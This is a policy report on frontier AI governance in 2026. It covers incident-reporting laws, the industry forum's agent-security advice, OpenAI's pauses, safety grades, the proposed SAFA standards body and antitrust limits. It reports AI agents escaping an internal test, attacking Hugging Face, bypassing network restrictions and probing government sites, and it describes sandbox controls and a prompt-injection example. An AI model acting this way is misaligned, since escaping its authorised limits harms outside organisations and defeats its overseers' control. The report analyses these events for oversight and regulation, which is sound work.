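The law filled only part of the gap. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition covers only four kinds of event: a theft of model weights that leads to someone being hurt, a loss of control that leads to someone being hurt, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that exposes data and injures nobody could fall outside all four. New York's law, which takes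 effect in January 2027, shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours but defines the incidents the same way.

The forum's information-sharing agreement covers a model's ability to act on its own, and it could have helped before July because Anthropic's breaches had begun in April. If Anthropic had recognised them quickly and warned the other members, OpenAI would have had more than two months to check the isolation of its own tests. No public evidence shows that any member sent or received such a warning, and on 10 September the forum listed no publication about the July incidents. Messages sent under the agreement are confidential, however, so members may have used it without any public record.

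### What the forum had recommended in June

The Frontier Model Forum published advice on controlling AI agents five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), dated 3 June, recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach, and giving them access only to what their task requires. It also advises companies to watch for unusual behaviour, keep records that would help an investigation, and ask a person to confirm actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

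The brief recommends limits that work regardless of what an agent has been persuaded to do. A model trained to ignore malicious instructions will sometimes follow them, but a network rule can still block all outgoing traffic. The brief also discusses a proposal that no agent in a high-risk setting should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. For example, an email assistant that reads messages from strangers could be tricked into forwarding its owner's private correspondence, but allowing it to write only to approved addresses would prevent this.

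The forum's advice is sound, but it mostly concerns outsiders hijacking agents that a company or user has put to work. In July, no outsider was involved, and the agents were still inside a developer's own test.

| What went wrong in July | What the June brief offered |
|---|---|
| Agents reached systems outside the test | Sandboxes, limits on outgoing traffic and minimal access, mainly for agents in normal use |
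| Agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack | A warning that agents may act against a user's intent, though the brief concentrates on malicious attacks |
| Hundreds of agents worked together | An acknowledgement that people cannot review every output of many agents, with better monitoring left to future research |
| OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents | General advice to monitor agents and keep logs |
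| An outside organisation was the victim | No advice on warning or helping it |

A better brief might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already knew the principle. Security engineers have used sandboxes for decades, and OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents but did not do it well enough. Inspectors might have prevented the attack by checking the test environment before each run, as the nuclear industry's teams check a control room, but the forum has no inspectors. The forum could more easily supply the missing advice on victims. Members could agree on whom to call, how quickly, and what to hand over when their own system breaks into someone else's.

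### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*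 (2026), attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

The forum members' shared thresholds explain little of this, because a model could fall below both cyber thresholds and still exceed its instructions. OpenAI's own Critical threshold, which requires safeguards during development, better explains the August pause, because OpenAI had said on 7 August that Astra might have reached it. But OpenAI had also learned less than three weeks earlier that its agents had attacked another company, which would have been reason enough to pause without any framework.

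In September, OpenAI stopped the training run on its own evidence, before outsiders could have known about the escape. Its reasons for the wider pause are less clear. A US senator had opened an investigation into OpenAI by then, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. The company had disclosed those incidents only hours earlier. OpenAI probably stopped because of internal tests and incidents, while public attention probably affected how much it stopped and how openly it said so.

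Rival companies' promises seem to have mattered less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development by July, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. OpenAI then paused alone, a month before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic also halted its outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, six months after dropping its promise to pause.

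Companies do sometimes stop without an agreement, at least for a few weeks and when the danger comes from systems they have seen misbehave. This restraint is narrower than what the old pledges described. A company whose agents are attacking strangers faces lawsuits and investigations, and it cannot sell a product that doesn't follow customers' instructions. It has less commercial reason to hold back a reliable model that would help a customer build a weapon. OpenAI also kept the decision to restart for itself, saying it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

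### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most detailed regular comparison of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and information sharing. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, and a company's overall score is its average across the six areas.

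The table combines the July scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. The last column gives the institute's 2026 findings on the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Where a company had published one, the description of its progress comes mainly from the company.

| Company | Forum member | December 2025 | July 2026 | Seoul commitments |
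|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | Framework substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | Framework substantially implemented |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | Signed, no framework published |
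| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | No | 1.17 | 0.65 | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 | Signed, no framework published |

The four forum members averaged 2.07 in July, about a C, and the five other companies averaged 0.64. These scores can't show that membership makes a company safer, because the index rewards some of the practices that the forum requires for admission, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employed safety researchers before the forum existed.

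The comparison is also partly circular. Under information sharing, the Future of Life Institute lists the forum's March 2025 agreement as evidence for each of the four members it grades, so they may get credit just for belonging. This affects only one of the 37 indicators and cannot explain most of the gap. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. All four members answered the institute's survey, but Z.ai was the only other company that did, so some of the low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure more than bad practice. The index does not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which make up a third of the forum's membership.

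Researchers would learn more by following companies before and after they joined the forum and comparing them with similar companies that stayed out. The index doesn't allow this comparison because all six members had already joined when its first edition appeared in November 2024. Its later editions offer little evidence that the forum improved its members' grades. The gap between members and other companies grew between December and July, mainly because the four non-members graded both times fell by about 0.35 on average. The members' average rose by only 0.03, entirely because of Meta. The change in the gap is also uncertain because the institute added two indicators and a new expert to the panel between the editions.

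Meta's record is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that forum membership raises standards quickly. In December 2025, nineteen months after Meta joined, the Future of Life Institute scored it slightly below xAI and Z.ai, neither of which was a member. Meta has since improved, rising from sixth place to fourth. The forum's guidance may have contributed to its new safety framework, but so may the European and American laws that were about to require one.

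The grades are also opinions, and some indicators reflect contested political views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which a company could reject while taking excellent precautions. But researchers using a different method gave similarly low marks. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework earned 34 percent. The study assessed the companies' written commitments and did not measure whether they kept them.

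In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His accusation goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI shelved a model two months later because of its own test results. The panel's more specific findings are harder to dismiss because they concern practices the forum itself recommends.

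No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel assessed, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face.

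## Plans for a standards body with power over its members, July to December 2026

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that could eventually keep dangerous models off the market. The attack on Hugging Face had ended the day before but was not yet public. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without the government supervision Hassabis had wanted.

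### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modeled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay for skilled researchers and the computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold a majority and that he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

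The body would choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". A company with such a model would voluntarily share it up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test it for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Hassabis expected companies to help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that no developer could train a model to pass them.

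Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download, but exempt models below the frontier. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough.

Hassabis did not say what would show that the tests were reliable, or set a date for making them mandatory. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical reasons for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

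Thirty days is a short time for this work, since OpenAI needed 25 days to reach its conclusion about Astra, a model its staff already knew well. A review before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI would have had to show the model to anyone.

The moving definition of a frontier model creates another gap. If the body raises the bar from a score of 70 in 2026 to 90 in 2027 because the best models have improved, a new model that scores 75 in 2027 would be exempt, although the body would have tested it a year earlier. The exemption might be reasonable for hacking, if defenders have fixed the flaws that such a model can find. It is harder to justify for biology, because a dangerous virus does not become safer when better AI models appear.

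### What FINRA can do

American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, demands their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of the rules, and a firm that objects to a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Losing membership usually ends a firm's business with the public, so a member cannot simply leave when it dislikes a decision.

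On 5 November 2026 FINRA fined a large brokerage $4.2 million for failings that included approving more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking who the customers were. More than 50 of those customers had sent a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to pay the fine, fix its checks, and hire an independent consultant to review how it carried out customers' trades.

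FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to give high-risk firms that label, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it.

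Fines would probably work even less well on AI companies. If a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million in sales, a $5 million fine would not persuade it to wait. A standards body could make the developer wait if it had the power to keep the model off the market, but the one Hassabis proposes would get that power only in its mandatory stage.

FINRA gives public representatives more seats on its board than industry representatives, to limit the industry's influence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that this may not be enough, because public members can have conflicts of interest too. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

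### Amodei's federal agency

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

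Amodei's plan would allow private organisations to run the tests if the government authorised and inspected them. It therefore differs from Hassabis's mainly in who makes the final decision, and when. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts Amodei's agency, which could block releases from the day it opened, with Hassabis's body, which would begin with voluntary reviews. It also describes a third proposal, from OpenAI's Sam Altman, for an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

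A federal agency would not depend on the companies' goodwill, and no company could resign from its jurisdiction. But it might lack experts, act slowly or favour the president's friends. Anthropic had experienced some improvised government control that June through the export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos. Amodei, whose essay appeared the same month, wanted to limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Hassabis, by contrast, told Axios that the restrictions showed the need for a more systematic process.

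Amodei published another essay on 30 November with five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, meant to keep people involved in AI development, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Hot Air, a conservative blog hostile to the plan, lists the other principles. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. These rules would have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. They would also let officials control research inside a company, which is much more intrusive than deciding what the company may sell.

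### How the federal plan became SAFA

The Trump administration at first seemed ready to adopt something like Hassabis's plan. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's input (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the SEC would oversee the regulator.

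The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) cites The Information's reporting that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it would go further.

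Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to coordinate, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

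A working group was discussing who might lead SAFA. The names included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano would be an awkward choice because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, one of the companies SAFA would judge.

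According to 李, the group planned four main tasks for SAFA:

- It would support testing by outside organisations before a model's release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- It would decide which organisations and people are qualified to audit AI companies.

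The third task could strengthen earlier promises such as the Seoul commitments, which left each company to decide which risks were intolerable. SAFA could require each member to state a limit before testing and to publish its reasons if it later changed that limit. Common rules on reporting incidents would also help, because the companies' own policies differ widely.

The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should run its own safety and capability tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members wanted SAFA to add to it because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. CAISI was also in some disarray. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that some people believed the centre had lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

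Industry money could pay for more thorough tests than CAISI can afford. But if SAFA tested its founders' models, it would have the same conflict of interest as a company checking its own work, and a developer might publicise whichever result suited it. Government testers can also use classified information about what real attackers find difficult. SAFA could avoid some of these problems by paying for test equipment and methods while CAISI and independent organisations ran the tests and judged the results.

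The group also had not decided who would belong. It did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first, though SAFA could assess them if their models became capable enough. The table compares what was known of SAFA in September with the body it was modeled on and with Hassabis's original plan.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
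| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Membership | Legally necessary for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review, later a condition of selling in the US | Rules undecided, with no law to require it |
| Access to companies | Can inspect firms and demand records | Models that companies share, later every frontier model | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market in the mandatory stage | None announced |

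Three news searches covering October to 4 December 2026 found no confirmed report that SAFA had launched. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, became chair of Google DeepMind and planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support AI principles that King Charles had sponsored. The principles are not meant to shape regulation.

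### Where SAFA's power would come from

A private body without statutory powers has to rely on contracts. SAFA's members could agree in advance to submit their models, let SAFA publish a failed result, and pay a penalty for breaking its rules. A court could then enforce the agreement. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a smaller contract of this kind in September, under which each would probe the other's commercial models for weaknesses.

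Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and a member could probably leave after giving notice. Members would have more to lose by leaving if large customers or insurers required SAFA's approval, which is how the nuclear industry's inspectorate gained much of its leverage. Otherwise a company can stop cooperating whenever cooperation becomes inconvenient. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, although it had usually allowed such testing over the previous two years.

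Congress could make SAFA's approval compulsory, but that would raise a constitutional problem. American courts limit how much government power a private organisation can exercise without agency supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Law professor Kevin Frazier asks whether a similar body for AI could survive such a challenge, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He also thinks the government's existing systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models. SAFA would need more government supervision as its power to shut companies out of the market grew, but its founders had given up on that supervision.

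### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law gives SAFA another reason to want a government supervisor. The Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually agree on technical standards, as the makers of plugs and sockets do, if the process is fair and they do not use the standard to shut out rivals, but they usually cannot agree to produce less.

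If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to use the same test of hacking ability and publish the results, each would still decide for itself when to release a model, so the agreement would probably be lawful. If they agreed that none of them would release a stronger model before March, customers would lose a choice that competition would have given them. The slowdown in Hassabis's plan is like the second agreement, and it would be much safer legally if a government agency ordered it.

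A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would have better evidence of danger than the engineers did, but a judge might still tell them to take that evidence to Congress.

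Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and finds only partial protection in existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts weigh the benefits of a joint research project. It also limits damages to the actual loss, rather than the usual triple, if the partners notify the authorities. Congress later extended some of this protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. The organisations must have open and balanced procedures, so a body run by three competitors might not qualify.

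Amodei proposed three steps to deal with this problem in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises them. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate, with an antitrust waiver allowing them to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

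Lawyers have described the waiver differently. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that it would let rival companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while Fladgate calls it a narrow waiver for coordinating safety standards. The difference matters because companies can do much of the work on standards under existing law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has claimed that the companies do not need a waiver. He may well be right about shared tests, incident reports and auditor qualifications, which make up most of SAFA's planned work, but his claim is much less convincing for an agreement to limit the pace of development.

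Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by leading companies to keep competitors out. The warning should make the companies cautious even about lawful standards, because an investigation is expensive whether or not they win.

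FINRA avoids most of this trouble because courts generally accept that the SEC's supervision takes the place of antitrust enforcement. SAFA would not have that protection. If it expelled a smaller company and that company lost customers, SAFA's founders might have to justify the expulsion in court. Congress could give SAFA a limited exemption, for example by letting members discuss pace only with officials present and requiring them to publish any agreement. Antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them down.

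### Who should write the rules

Hassabis's plan drew praise from people who seldom agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

The best argument for an industry-funded body is that it can start quickly and pay for expertise. AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and governments can rarely match their salaries. A private body can also rewrite a test within weeks when models pass it too easily, while an agency may need months to change a regulation and Congress may need years to change a law. Even an imperfect voluntary body would give a later regulator trained staff and working methods.

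Smaller developers fear that the largest companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

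Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues against Amodei's plan on economic grounds. It says Anthropic would accept outside evaluators voluntarily, then ask governments to impose them on competitors, who might find them harder to afford. Outside evaluation can be expensive. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, also a hostile account. That is $200 million a year, more than 60 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

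Developers of open models also object that a rule requiring lasting safeguards on every dangerous model could amount to a ban on the most capable open ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair a safeguard that somebody gets around, but the developer of an open model cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded. Such a rule might also weaken defenders. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American models hindered its defense.

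Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most start-ups and universities, and he offered open-source developers a place on the board. But the exemption would not help developers of the strongest open models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection also does not show that strong open models are safe. If an open model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its low price and wide availability would add to the danger. A fair body would apply the same capability test to open and closed models and let people who do not work for the closed developers help set the threshold.

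Advocates of public regulation accept a limited role for industry bodies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that such bodies can do narrow jobs but cannot replace public oversight. The people a catastrophe would harm have no vote in a trade body, but they can vote out a government that protects them badly and use the courts and public records to challenge its decisions.

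Nguyen and colleagues propose a compromise. Money from outside the AI industry would pay for the standards, so that no company could influence the definition of "safe". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Any funding agreement would guarantee the testers access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that a company could not keep paying while shutting them out. They also point out that a body with early access to every leading model would learn facts that matter to national security, giving foreign spies good reason to target it, a problem FINRA never had.

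This division of work is better than the reported plan for SAFA, in which the companies would fund the body, help choose its leaders and probably approve its standards. It is also harder to achieve, because someone outside the industry has to fund it and a government has to require access. Kahn concluded in July that a body like FINRA might not be the best model but could be the closest thing available under the current administration. By September the administration was unwilling to support even that.

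### What binds the companies in the meantime

While SAFA remained a plan, companies made promises to governments, and several governments passed or prepared laws.

| Measure | Who has agreed or must comply | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
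| Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Some independent testing, early warnings and shutdown of failing systems | Voluntary, with enforcement unclear |
| Australia's AI Standards | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Security controls, outside evaluation and rapid incident reports | Planned law with penalties |
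| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published framework and reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois' audit law | Frontier developers | An independent compliance audit every year | Audits begin in 2028 |

Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, although their chief executives, Zuckerberg and Huang, had helped to stop the draft executive order. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the six signatories.

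On 3 December the administration met the signatories and announced dates for parts of the accord, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for preventing its models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

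These are the most specific deadlines that the leading American developers have accepted together. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, and the announcement did not define a qualified auditor. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still meet the deadline. SAFA's planned qualifications for auditors would address this weakness only if SAFA existed and the companies agreed to use its list.

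The signatories of the Paris call promised to disclose what their models can do, develop common technical standards and work out joint responses to new threats. Cohere signed, which supports Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. The two companies planning a standards body with Google had both signed.

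Australia went further after an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare statistics portal, announcing on 10 November that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government had published no draft law, starting date or definition of the models it would cover. The government also had not said whether it would limit how officials could use the information in incident reports. A company may hide a near miss if its report could become evidence against it.

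Several bipartisan bills in the US Congress would require audits, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. The binding rules therefore came from the states. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave an expert group two months to recommend how to strengthen the state's law, and he urged Congress to make that law a national minimum.

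State laws can also give legal weight to standards that companies write for themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. If SAFA published a rule on isolating AI agents during tests, for example, and a company adopted it in its framework, California law would require the company to follow it, even though SAFA itself could not fine the company.

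The law does not specify how many companies must agree to form a consensus. Three large developers might claim one even if Meta, xAI and smaller companies disagreed. Auditors will face a similar question in Illinois. They can easily check whether a company published a required document, but they will need a standard to judge whether its tests were good enough. An industry standard may be the only detailed one available.

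In Europe, companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code generally calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks. Regulators decide whether a company has complied, but they too may look to established industry practice to judge what a competent test involves. SAFA's founders could therefore influence the rules for competitors that never joined, which is a strong reason to let those competitors and the public help write its standards.
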